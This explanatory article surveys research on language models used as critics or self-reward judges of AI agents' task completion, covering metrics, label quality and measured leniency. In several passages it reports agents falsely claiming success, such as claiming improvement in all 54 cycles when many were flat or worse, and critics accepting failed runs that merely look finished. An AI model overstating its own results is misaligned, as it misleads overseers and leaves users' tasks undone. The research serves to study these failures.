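# Why untuned language models are unreliable self-reward critics of task completion in agents

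## How an agent comes to judge and reward itself

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out a task over many steps. The model receives the current state of a web page, a file system or a robot's camera and writes a command, and ordinary software then executes it and returns the result. When the run ends, a person or a program must decide whether the agent did what the user asked. A language model that makes this decision is called a *critic* (also a judge, verifier or reward model). It is a *self-reward critic* if it runs on the same model as the agent and its verdict serves as the agent's reward.

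Such a critic is inexpensive and can judge almost any task that a person can describe in words. But language models without special training for the job are often bad at it, and they accept failed runs far more often than they reject successful ones.

### One task through the loop

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of an agent that has to put the cheapest opaque phone case into a shopping basket. The agent works in VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks in a simulated web browser, with a shop, a classified ads site and a discussion forum.

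The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot in which software has drawn a numbered box around everything clickable. It writes a short rationale and one command, for example to click on box 38, to type "opaque phone case" into the search field, or to go back a page. The browser executes the command and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent issues a stop command, meaning that it judges the task complete, or has used up its 30 steps. The record of the task and what the agent saw, wrote and did is called the *trajectory*.

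The critic's prompt first describes its job, which is to supervise an agent navigating the web, and lists the commands the agent can use. It also says that the critic should not assume beforehand that the work is right or wrong, should give the screenshots the most weight, and should ignore efficiency. The prompt then gives the task, followed by the screenshots and commands in order, without the agent's written rationales. The last part defines three labels: success if the agent did everything necessary, partial success if it did most of it, and failure if its steps were mostly incorrect. The model writes out its reasoning, then a label, then feedback for the agent. Code then finds the label and converts "success" to 1 and the other two labels to 0.

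In symbols, the verdict is

r = h(y), with y drawn from P(y | q, τ, C),

where q is the task, τ the trajectory, C the rest of the prompt, y the text that the model writes, and h the rule that turns this text into a number. Nothing in the expression touches the basket. The critic has access to it only as far as a screenshot happens to show it, and the number depends on which words the model finds probable after reading the record. An *oracle*, meaning a reference answer on whether the run succeeded, comes from somewhere else. In VisualWebArena it comes from a script that a person wrote for the task and that can inspect the state of the site directly.

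The effect of the critic's verdict depends on its purpose. In one experiment by Andrade and colleagues, the critic read the trajectory as soon as the agent issued its stop command. If the critic found the task complete, the run ended. Otherwise, its feedback was added to the agent's context and the agent continued. Agent and critic were both Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, so the model was in effect judging whether its own run could end.

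### Why anyone wants a critic

A script that inspects the basket is clearly the better check where one exists, but writing one is slow. For the phone case task, whoever writes it must decide in advance how opaque the case has to be, and whether the agent must sort the results by price or may find the cheapest case by luck. They must then start again for the next task.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward* that such scripts cover only a handful of curated tasks. The scripts also cannot be used on old recordings, because there is no longer a live environment to inspect. The team used human labels for its own benchmark of 1,019 trajectories of agents using computers and phones. Three annotators read each trajectory in full, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The labelling took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per trajectory in the final set. Training can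 require millions of verdicts, and at that rate one million would take one person nearly 400 working years.

So researchers use models as judges instead. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which trains agents on a wide mix of computer tasks, does this because it calls checking the resulting system state for each task infeasible. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), describes using model judges for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules.

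### Four uses of a verdict

The most immediate use of such judgments is deciding when an agent should stop. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a feature now built into major platforms, in which the user writes a completion condition and a separate small model judges after every turn whether the agent has met it. If the judge wrongly accepts the work, it stays unfinished, while a wrong rejection usually just adds some steps. A wrong rejection can also do more harm, as in a run printed by Andrade and colleagues in which the agent had a correct answer, but the critic demanded a further comparison and the agent ran out of steps while trying to make it.

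A verdict can also trigger another attempt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave this loop its standard form. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the trajectory. A third component then writes a short reflection on what went wrong and saves it in the actor's memory for the next attempt. The cycle repeats, without changing the model's weights, until the evaluator judges the run correct. The loop's success depends heavily on the evaluator. When Andrade and colleagues supplied oracle verdicts, three rounds of reflection raised their agent's success rate in VisualWebArena by up to 21 percentage points. When an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash critic replaced the oracle, the same agent soon stopped improving.

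The third use is filtering. A developer collects many runs, throws out those the critic rejects, and fine-tunes the agent on the rest, training it further to imitate them.

Finally, the verdict can be the reward in *reinforcement learning*. The agent attempts many tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Formally, the algorithm looks for the weights θ that maximise the expected reward r(τ) over trajectories τ produced by the agent with those weights. When a critic supplies the reward, r(τ) is the critic's judgment of the run, which is a proxy for actual success. Filtering and reinforcement learning both use the verdict to change the weights, so a mistaken acceptance can affect the agent's behaviour in later runs.

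"Reward" has a looser sense too. Andrade and colleagues use the word for any score that a critic assigns, whether or not training follows.

### The first loops of this kind

Retry loops made self-evaluation popular in the spring of 2023, using models that newer ones have long since overtaken. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote an answer, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. The gains were large where quality was a matter of preference. They were close to nil in mathematics (GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%), because ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Reflexion solved 130 of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, but it relied on a hand-written rule that called for reflection once the agent kept repeating itself or had taken more than 30 actions. For the question-answering results,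 the feedback came from a comparison with the reference answer. Shinn and colleagues also tried a language model as the evaluator, and they listed the dependence on self-evaluation among the method's disadvantages.

Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction with and without an answer key in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. When the key was used to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without it, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7% after two rounds of self-correction, and on a test of common-sense questions it fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. This failure differs slightly from the one seen in agents today.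 When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it made a right answer wrong more often than it fixed a wrong one, whereas critics of agents mostly err by accepting bad runs. The tests also used questions with a single answer and no environment to act in.

### What "untuned" means

A critic is *untuned* if nobody has trained it to judge task completion. Nearly all the models in question have had other training, including instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, and preference training, which steers it towards answers that people rate highly. Many have also been trained in long step-by-step reasoning. An untuned critic can still be given guidance in its prompt, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The phone-case critic, for example, is untuned even though it has a list of rules and three defined labels.

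By contrast, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, expanded a few human-labelled trajectories into 10,000 labelled ones and trained a model on them to judge computer-use agents. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, this critic matched or beat the tasks' own rule-based checks, measured by the trained agents' success on goals held out from training. The weaknesses of untuned critics therefore do not prove that a model cannot judge task completion reliably.

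Developers of commercial models publish little about the training data, which may well include judgments of agent runs. For these models, "untuned" can only mean that the researchers who tested them did not train them on such judgments themselves.

### Who judges whom

The simplest way to judge whether an agent has completed a task is to accept its own verdict, given as a stop command or a closing message that the work is done. The agent produces this verdict in the same context as the work. Park and Choi tested such claims by having one frontier agent make repeated changes in pursuit of an open-ended goal and measuring the effect on simulated users the agent could not access. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured result stayed flat or got worse in 56% of them, so its claims could not distinguish the cycles that helped from those that didn't.

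Alternatively, the same model can judge in a new session that starts with only the critic's prompt and the trajectory, so the critic has the agent's weights but not its memory of the work. The VisualWebArena experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles used this setup. So did the much newer *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and judged whether each action had achieved its aim. Of 264 actions that human annotators had marked as failed, it judged 19 successful, the fewest of any critic in the comparison. A critic that shares the agent's model is therefore not necessarily lenient, at least when the model is very strong and judges single actions rather than long runs.

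Each training update changes the agent's weights. If the critic shares those weights, it changes too, so the standard shifts while the agent is learning to meet it. Developers can avoid this by using a frozen earlier copy of the model as the critic. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes separate checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) for agent and evaluator among its recommended safeguards. The agent and the frozen copy diverge as training continues, but they start with the same errors.

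A different model can judge the agent's work instead, as in the platforms' completion checks. Sun and colleagues tested 27 critics this way, on runs by agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families.

When the agent's model judges a run in a fresh context, or a frozen copy of the model does, the verdict counts as self-reward if it serves as the agent's reward. The agent's closing claim that it completed the task counts only if the system acts on it without further checks, as in one condition of Park and Choi's experiment. Judgment by a different model is not self-reward, but much of the evidence comes from this arrangement because the practical way to compare many critics is to give them all the same fixed set of runs.

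That evidence still bears on self-reward because the critic is given the same kind of record and prompt in both cases. A model that misreads another agent's trajectory has no obvious way to read its own more accurately. Andrade and colleagues also found that critics from different model families than the agent tended to be lenient, so shared weights cannot be the whole cause of the leniency.

Results from tests in which one model judges another may not fully carry over to a model judging itself, for two reasons. First, Ren and colleagues warn that a loop in which evaluator and agent are closely coupled may reinforce their common blind spots, and a test with a different model can miss these. In one VisualWebArena run, the agent and critic, both Gemini 2.5 Flash, each failed to count the objects in an image correctly, and the critic passed the failed run. Second, Andrade and colleagues found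 that weaker critics were more lenient, and that critics were more lenient towards the runs of stronger agents. Tests in which a small model passes the failures of a much stronger agent may therefore overstate how badly the stronger agent would judge itself.

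## How a critic's reliability is tested

Researchers test a critic on runs whose outcomes they already know. They let one or more agents attempt a set of tasks, save the trajectories, and have an oracle label each one a success or a failure. The critic receives the tasks and trajectories without the labels and judges every run. The researchers count how often it accepts a run the oracle labeled a failure and how often it rejects one the oracle labeled a success.

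A critic being tested must have no way to find out the correct label except by judging the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), coding models judged patches written by agents running on the same model. Tests determined whether a patch had worked, so the critic got read-only access to the code. It could open and search files but could not run the tests.

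### Scoring a verdict

Each run falls into one of four groups: successes the critic accepted (true positives, TP), successes it rejected (false negatives, FN), failures it rejected (true negatives, TN) and failures it accepted (false positives, FP). The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), also "recall" | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the successful runs does the critic accept? |
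| True negative rate (TNR) | TN / (TN + FP) | What share of the failed runs does it reject? |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all runs | How often is the verdict right? |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | How often would it be right if half the runs had succeeded? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of the accepted runs are real successes? |

TPR and TNR each concern only one kind of run, so the agent's success rate does not enter into them directly. It does enter into accuracy and precision. If s is the share of runs that succeeded, then

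accuracy = s · TPR + (1 − s) · TNR

precision = s · TPR / (s · TPR + (1 − s) · (1 − TNR)).

The effect on precision is large. In OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a desktop computer, Andrade and colleagues measured a TPR of 97% and a TNR of 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic of a different model, UI-TARS-1.5, which succeeded in 22% of its runs. Suppose this critic judges 10,000 such runs:

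- 2,200 runs succeeded and 7,800 failed.
- The critic accepts 97% of the successes, which is 2,134 runs.
- It rejects 63% of the failures, which is 4,914 runs, and accepts the other 2,886.
- It is right about 2,134 + 4,914 = 7,048 runs, so its accuracy is about 70%.
- It accepts 2,134 + 2,886 = 5,020 runs, of which 2,134 are real successes. Its precision is about 43%.

So a developer who used this critic to collect good examples would get more failed runs than successful ones, even though the critic misses hardly any successful runs.

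If the agent instead succeeds half the time, the same critic accepts 4,850 of 5,000 successes. Of 5,000 failures, it rejects 3,150 and accepts 1,850. Accuracy rises to 80%, and precision rises to 4,850 / 6,700, or about 72%. Balanced accuracy is 80% in both cases. If the agent succeeded in only 5% of its runs, precision would be about 12%. The critic's acceptances are therefore least reliable on tasks at which the agent rarely succeeds. Precision figures from two test sets are comparable only if the success rates are similar.

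### Scoring a stated probability

Some critics output a probability of success instead of a verdict. For run i, pᵢ is that probability and yᵢ is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

*Discrimination* is how well the probabilities separate successes from failures, whatever their average level. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which tests whether agents can tell feasible tasks from blocked ones, gives it in the form

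AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ · P(p⁺ = p⁻).

The AUROC is the chance that a critic states a higher probability of success for a randomly chosen successful run than for a randomly chosen failed one, counting only finished runs and giving half credit for ties. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities match the rate at which success occurs. The simplest check is overconfidence, the mean of pᵢ minus the mean of yᵢ, which shows whether the critic promises too much on average. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in it. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting the runs into bins by stated probability, usually ten of equal width, and comparing each bin with its own success rate:

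ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |mean p in bin k − success rate in bin k|,

where nₖ is the number of runs in bin k and n the total. An ECE of 0.3 means that the stated figures are off by 30 percentage points on average.

The Brier score is the mean of (pᵢ − yᵢ)², where pᵢ is the critic's estimated probability that run i succeeds and yᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses it to train agents because it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an honest estimate gets the best expected score. If a run's true chance of success is q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q.

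Three invented critics show how far the measures can diverge. Each judges the same ten runs, of which three succeeded.

| Critic's answers | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every run | +0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 30% for every run | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% for successes, 85% for failures | +0.58 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The critic that always answers 30% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between runs. The last critic is badly overconfident, but a developer who kept only the runs it scored above 90% would keep every successful run and no failed ones. Lowering every estimate by the same amount can reduce ECE, so a lower ECE does not prove that a critic has become better at spotting failures. Kaddour and colleagues check for this by measuring whether a new prompt lowers the estimates more for failed runs than for successful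 ones.

### Where the labels come from

All these measures treat the oracle as correct. Scripts like those in VisualWebArena can check, for example, a shop's database, and nothing the agent writes about its own work changes what they find there. But each script covers only the outcomes its author foresaw.

Programming tasks often come with tests that can check the result. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) labels runs on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, using each project's unit tests. These are small programs that call a piece of code and compare its result with the expected one. They need very few resources to run, but a faulty patch can pass if no test covers the fault.

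Human annotators can judge whether an agent did what the user meant, even on tasks that no script could check. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used example of this approach. It contains 1,302 trajectories on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks, which range from shopping and forum posts to live web searches and office software. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

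Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed each run's screenshots, actions and written reasoning. They recorded whether the agent had reached the goal, taken unnecessary actions with possible side effects, or got stuck repeating the same actions. If the screenshots were unclear, they could open the website itself. They discussed disputed runs until they agreed. As a check, a second annotator labelled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, one of the benchmarks, and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

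Lù and colleagues then tested 12 critics on the 1,106 trajectories they had set aside. They chose precision as the main measure because every false acceptance puts a failed run into the training data. The most precise critic, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a TPR of 83.1%, and results varied between websites. Only about a quarter of the runs were successful, so it must have rejected nearly nine in ten failures. Its precision was modest in large part because successful runs were rare.

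The models are also old. The best of the 12 critics reached 65% on the VisualWebArena part of the collection. Andrade and colleagues later obtained 73% on the same part with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% with a newer OpenAI reasoning model, both untuned.

Human labels are imperfect too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine graduate students label 931 runs of phone agents, with two to four students per run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion, almost the same rate as in AgentRewardBench. Discussion settles the final label, but when a critic matches those labels about 90% of the time, some of its errors may be on runs with no clear answer.

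### How labels go wrong

Lù and colleagues also compared the verdicts of the benchmarks' own scripts with the experts'. The scripts had a precision of 83.8%, well above any critic's, but a TPR of only 55.9%, so they marked 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful as failures. One WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed because the script accepted only the park's name by itself.

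Such faults can change the ranking of agents. On WebArena, the scripts ranked GPT-4o below Qwen2.5-VL, with success rates of 25.6% and 29.5%, but the experts ranked it above, with 42.3% and 33.3%. Some scripts are less strict. Wang and colleagues found that the built-in checker for AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, matched human labels 94.6% of the time.

Andrade and colleagues found so many faults in VisualWebArena's scripts that they corrected them before testing any critic. Some scripts enforced conditions that were not in the task, such as ending on the product's own page. Others contained wrong prices or links, or mishandled punctuation and time zones.

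The scripts also erred in the other direction, by being too lenient. One task told the agent to subscribe to every forum that met certain conditions, but no such forum existed. The script checked only that there were no new subscriptions, so an agent that did nothing passed. Another script ran an image classifier over every picture on a page, including thumbnails, and counted a single match as success. Some scripts used a language model to compare answers, so the oracle itself relied partly on a model's judgment.

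The corrections raised the scripts' TPR against the AgentRewardBench experts' labels from 58% to 92% and their TNR from 96% to 100%. Scripts that miss successes make a critic look more lenient than it is. Among 1,000 runs like those the experts labelled, about 290 would be successful. The original scripts would pass 169 of these and 29 of the 710 real failures, and they would fail the other 802 runs, including 121 successes. A perfect critic would accept exactly the 290 successes, but scored against the original scripts, it would have a precision of only 58% and would seem to have accepted 15% of the failed runs (121 of 802).

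Lenient scripts distort the result the other way. When a task is to buy the cheapest product of some kind, an agent may buy the first search result, which happens to be the cheapest. VisualWebArena's script passes this run because it checks only the purchase. A critic that rejects the run because the agent never compared prices then has a lower TPR, although many people would agree with the critic.

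Sun and colleagues' annotators followed a stricter rule, which counted even a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified it in the environment. The same verdict on such a run can therefore be wrong in one study and right in another, so a critic's TPR and TNR depend on how the study defines success.

### What can make a critic look better than it is

A critic's TNR depends on how obvious the failures are. Some of the failed runs in AgentRewardBench end in long loops or "page not found" errors, partly because of bugs in the browser software, and Andrade and colleagues argue that such runs inflate critics' scores. In their own OSWorld tests, three critics rejected on average 89% of the failed runs that lasted more than 30 steps, but only 41% of those that ended within ten. The long runs made up 42% of the sample and almost never succeeded, so they raised the overall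 TNR to 70%. Andrade and colleagues therefore built a stronger agent for VisualWebArena, which succeeded in 47% of its tasks and failed in less obvious ways.

A similar problem affects the AUROC. Long runs fail more often, so a critic can rank runs fairly well by length alone. Hathidara recorded the runs of a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, in three text environments and predicted success at each step using only the step number and the length of the agent's output. This predictor reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. *Confidence Comes from Experience* leaves step counts out of its method because they predict failure for spurious reasons.

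The AUROC can also be high merely because the critic distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. Hathidara therefore proposes comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. This test is harder, and it is more relevant when a developer wants to pick the best of several attempts.

If most runs in a test set have the same outcome, a critic that always gives that answer scores well. In the OSWorld example above, a program that always answers "failure" would have an accuracy of 78%, higher than the real critic's 70%, even though it would never identify a successful run. Sun and colleagues point out that on their hardest subset, where 70% of the runs failed, always answering "failure" ties with the best of 27 critics. The balanced accuracy of that constant answer is 50%, the same as random guessing.

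Even on a well-balanced set, accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake a critic makes. On the AndroidWorld runs in Wang and colleagues' collection, critics based on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were both 88.8% accurate. But the GPT-5.2 critic had a precision of 93.7% and the Qwen critic had 80.2%, so the Qwen critic's errors were much more often false acceptances.

Which error matters more depends on how the critic is used. Wang and colleagues also tested how well 30 combinations of judging method and model ranked agents by success rate. A combination's balanced accuracy correlated strongly with how closely its ranking matched the human one (a rank correlation of 0.87), while its precision was uncorrelated (0.00). When a critic filters training data, however, accepting bad runs corrupts the data, while wrongly rejecting some good runs wastes data.

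Small differences between critics may also be due to chance. When Sun and colleagues reran the same critic on the same inputs with some sampling randomness, 6–9% of the verdicts changed. With only 100 tasks, as in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for a single AUROC can stretch from 0.50, which is pure guessing, to 0.75, which is a useful signal.

To find out why a critic fails, researchers change one condition and keep the others fixed. They may remove the agent's written reasoning or some of the screenshots from the record, or compare how the critic judges runs by its own model and by other models. They may also change the prompt, asking the critic to look for faults instead of confirming success, or to describe a good run before it reads the real one. To measure the effect of training, they compare a model with a copy trained on labelled trajectories, using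 the same test runs for both.

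## Failed runs accepted as successes

Most untuned critics accept more than 90% of successful runs (TPR) but reject a far smaller share of failed ones (TNR). The two rates would be close if the critics erred equally in both directions, so the gap indicates *leniency bias*, which Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias.

### Fourteen critics on web and desktop runs

Andrade and colleagues had their critics judge about 1,300 runs from two agents. The benchmarks' scripts labeled 47% of the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent's runs in VisualWebArena as successful, and 22% of UI-TARS-1.5's runs in OSWorld. The critics received the same kind of prompt as in the phone-case example.

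The table gives the results for eight of the 14 critics, in percent, averaged over the two environments.

| Critic | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96 | 34 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 | 40 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92 | 44 | 68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 51 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 64 | 77 |
| o4-mini | 88 | 71 | 79.5 |
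| GPT-5 | 86 | 78 | 82 |

All 14 models accepted successful runs at a higher rate than they rejected failed ones. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 96% of the successful runs but also 60% of the failed ones, so its approval was weak evidence of success. GPT-5, the best of the group, still accepted 22% of the failed runs.

GPT-5 is stricter than GPT-4.1 Mini, which lowers its TPR by ten points. But its TNR is 38 points higher, far more than strictness alone would explain, so it is also better at telling good runs from bad ones. Balanced accuracy captures this improvement.

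In one failed run, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, put a result in the basket and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The critic reasoned step by step that the run was correct. It also approved another run in which the agent gave an answer that nothing in the record supported.

Faulty labels can explain only a small part of these acceptances. The corrected VisualWebArena scripts missed 8% of the successes in AgentRewardBench. If they missed the same share here, about 8% of the VisualWebArena runs labeled as failures were really successes, and a critic would be right to accept them. GPT-5 accepted 29% of the failed web runs, and faulty labels might account for six or seven of those 29 percentage points. They make little difference to the result for GPT-4.1 Mini, which accepted 69%.

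### Reasoning, scales and repeated votes

Andrade and colleagues tried two remedies with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic. They had it think harder, and they sampled eight answers per run with high randomness and took the most frequent one.

| How the critic answered | Web: TPR / TNR | Desktop: TPR / TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Label only, no written reasoning | 91 / 44 | 97 / 60 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90 / 47 | 97 / 63 |
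| Step-by-step reasoning, two labels instead of three | 90 / 36 | 99 / 61 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, most frequent of eight answers | 92 / 48 | 97 / 62 |
| Built-in reasoning mode, largest budget | 90 / 55 | 95 / 73 |
| Built-in reasoning mode, most frequent of eight answers | 91 / 55 | 95 / 71 |

Telling the model to reason step by step raised TNR by three points. Its built-in reasoning mode, which comes from training it to work through problems at length, added another eight to ten points with almost no loss in TPR. Even then, the critic accepted 45% of the failed web runs.

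The answer scale also mattered, but changing it did not fix the problem. With only two labels, the TNR on web runs fell from 47% to 36%. The critic apparently uses "partial success", which counts as a failure, for runs it doubts. The team tried 28 scoring templates, including scores from 1 to 10, lists of true-or-false statements, reordered labels and rephrased ones. On average, the critic marked about 13 percentage points more runs as successes than the oracle did. Its scores clustered at the top of the numerical scales, and it hardly ever chose "uncertain" when a template offered it.

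Voting fails because it reinforces whichever verdict the model is more likely to give on a run. If p is the chance that one sampled verdict on a particular run is right, and the samples are independent, a majority of many votes is almost certainly right when p is above one half and almost certainly wrong when p is below it. Sampled verdicts were right 91% of the time on successful web runs but only 48% of the time on failed ones. If p were exactly 0.48 for every failed run, a majority of nine votes would be right 45% of the time, slightly less often than a single vote.

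In reality p varies between runs. If it were 0.91 for every successful run, a majority of eight would recognise more than 99% of them, but the measured TPR with voting was 92%. The critic must therefore get some runs wrong nearly every time it judges them. So the 48% on failed runs is largely an average over failures it usually catches and failures it usually misses. Voting makes the critic more consistent on both kinds but barely changes the average, because repeated sampling removes only random error and most of this error isn't random.

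A majority rule discards some useful information, because failed runs tend to get fewer votes for success than successful runs do. Andrade and colleagues used 605 labelled runs to learn how the share of success votes relates to actual success, and set the cut-off accordingly. On held-out web runs, TNR rose from 40% to 68%, while TPR fell from 93% to 77%. Setting the cut-off this way requires labels from the same kind of task, and such labels are scarce.

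The 28 templates changed the form of the answer but not what the critic had to look for. *CUARewardBench* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team, compared prompts that asked the critic to look for different things, using 272 desktop runs with human labels. One prompt asked the critic to describe each screenshot and then decide whether the agent had succeeded. The open model GLM-4.5V had a TPR of 92.8% and a TNR of 70.7% with this prompt. When another prompt also asked for redundant steps, the first error and better actions, the same model was stricter, with a TPR of 77.0% and a TNR of 83.5%. Its balanced accuracy barely changed (82% and 80%), so a prompt can reverse the direction of a critic's errors without making it better at telling success from failure.

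### Twenty-seven critics against human labels

Sun and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026 on runs that people had labelled. Their annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions for live websites, Windows, Ubuntu Linux and Android phones, and kept about 800 after checking one another's work. The agents took up to 100 steps per task, and 440 of the 1,019 runs in the final set succeeded. Each of the 27 critics received all of the agent's reasoning and actions and the last five screenshots. The prompt included a warning that the record might contain false claims of success.

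Sun and colleagues also selected a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones their annotators had at first disagreed on. About 70% of these runs failed, and many of the failures read like completed tasks. The table shows results for six critics, in percent.

| Critic | All runs: TPR | All runs: TNR | Hard set: TPR | Hard set: TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
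| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 30.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.1 | 54.9 | 97.7 | 2.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy on the full set, 89.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 89.5%. Both accepted failed runs and rejected successful ones at similar rates. Most of the others were lenient, with 23 of the 27 having a higher true positive rate (successful runs accepted) than true negative rate (failed runs rejected).

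Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one overall, and about two to one among the strongest critics. Critics had more chances to accept wrongly because 57% of the runs were failures, but this explains only a small part of the ratio. Based on the published rates, the 27 critics accepted an average of 23% of failures and rejected an average of 7% of successes.

In two-thirds of all errors, the agent stopped short of the goal and the critic accepted the run anyway, typically because the agent said it had finished. Sun and colleagues found the same direction of error when they ran eight critics on existing OSWorld runs. In 88% of the disagreements between the critics and the benchmark's scripts, the critic accepted a run that the script had failed. That figure probably overstates the bias, since such scripts also fail some successful runs.

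### The strict minority

Four critics erred towards strictness: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and, by a single percentage point, GPT-5. GPT-5.2, the most extreme, wrongly rejected about 119 of the 440 successes and wrongly accepted about 45 of the 579 failures. Sun and colleagues write that accepting an incomplete task is the leading error of every critic and makes up at least 48% of its mistakes. Their figures for GPT-5.2 contradict this, because all its wrong acceptances together make up little more than a quarter of its errors.

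Strict critics tend to penalise an agent for reaching the goal by an unexpected route, or to mistake a detour for a failure. Some reject a run because the last screen doesn't visibly confirm the result. A stricter critic doesn't necessarily have better judgment. GPT-5.2 caught 92% of the failures and the much older GPT-4o caught only 69%, but their balanced accuracy was nearly the same, at 82.6% and 82.9%.

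Untuned critics therefore usually err by being too lenient, but not always. A developer who switches models, even to a newer one from the same company, may get a critic that rejects successful runs instead.

### Failures that look like successes

On the hard set, every critic's accuracy fell by 20 to 43 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped to 69.7%, and the average across critics dropped to 52%. Qwen3-VL-235B accepted 97.5% of the failed runs as successes.

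Combining the two sets of figures shows that most of the wrongly accepted failures were in the hard set, which contains 198 failures, compared with 381 in the rest of the collection. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted about 64 failures, about 60 of them in the hard set. GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 179, about 164 of them in the hard set, which leaves only about 15 among the other 381.

This concentration may come partly from how the team chose the hard runs, which it describes as cases where critics commonly fail. Even so, the critics seem to catch failures that are plain from the record rather than accept every run. But when a run looks finished, the weaker critics accept it whether or not it succeeded. On the hard set, GPT-4o accepted 91% of the successes and 83% of the failures.

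A critic's average accuracy therefore also depends on how many deceptive failures the agent produces, which fits Andrade and colleagues' finding that critics are more lenient towards stronger agents. A critic that is right 90% of the time today could do worse on the same tasks when a stronger agent attempts them.

### More thinking and more critics

In this test, Sun and colleagues compared pairs of settings for the same model and found that extra reasoning helped little. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.8 percentage points when it reasoned before answering. Claude Opus 4.6, which already reasoned at length, gained 0.4 points at its maximum setting. GPT-5.5 went from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest, the best accuracy the study reports for any single critic.

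Adding critics helped about as little. A majority vote of the top three was about one percentage point more accurate than the best single critic, at several times the cost. The leading critics tended to fail on the same runs, which limited how much they could correct one another, though in principle different models can do this and repeated samples from one model cannot. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was about 0.71, and critics from different companies agreed almost as much as critics from the same one.

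At least one of the critics was right on 99% of the runs, but for a yes-or-no question this is weak evidence that the correct answer can usually be recovered from their votes. If one critic always accepted and another always rejected, one of them would be right every time, but nobody could tell from their votes which one.

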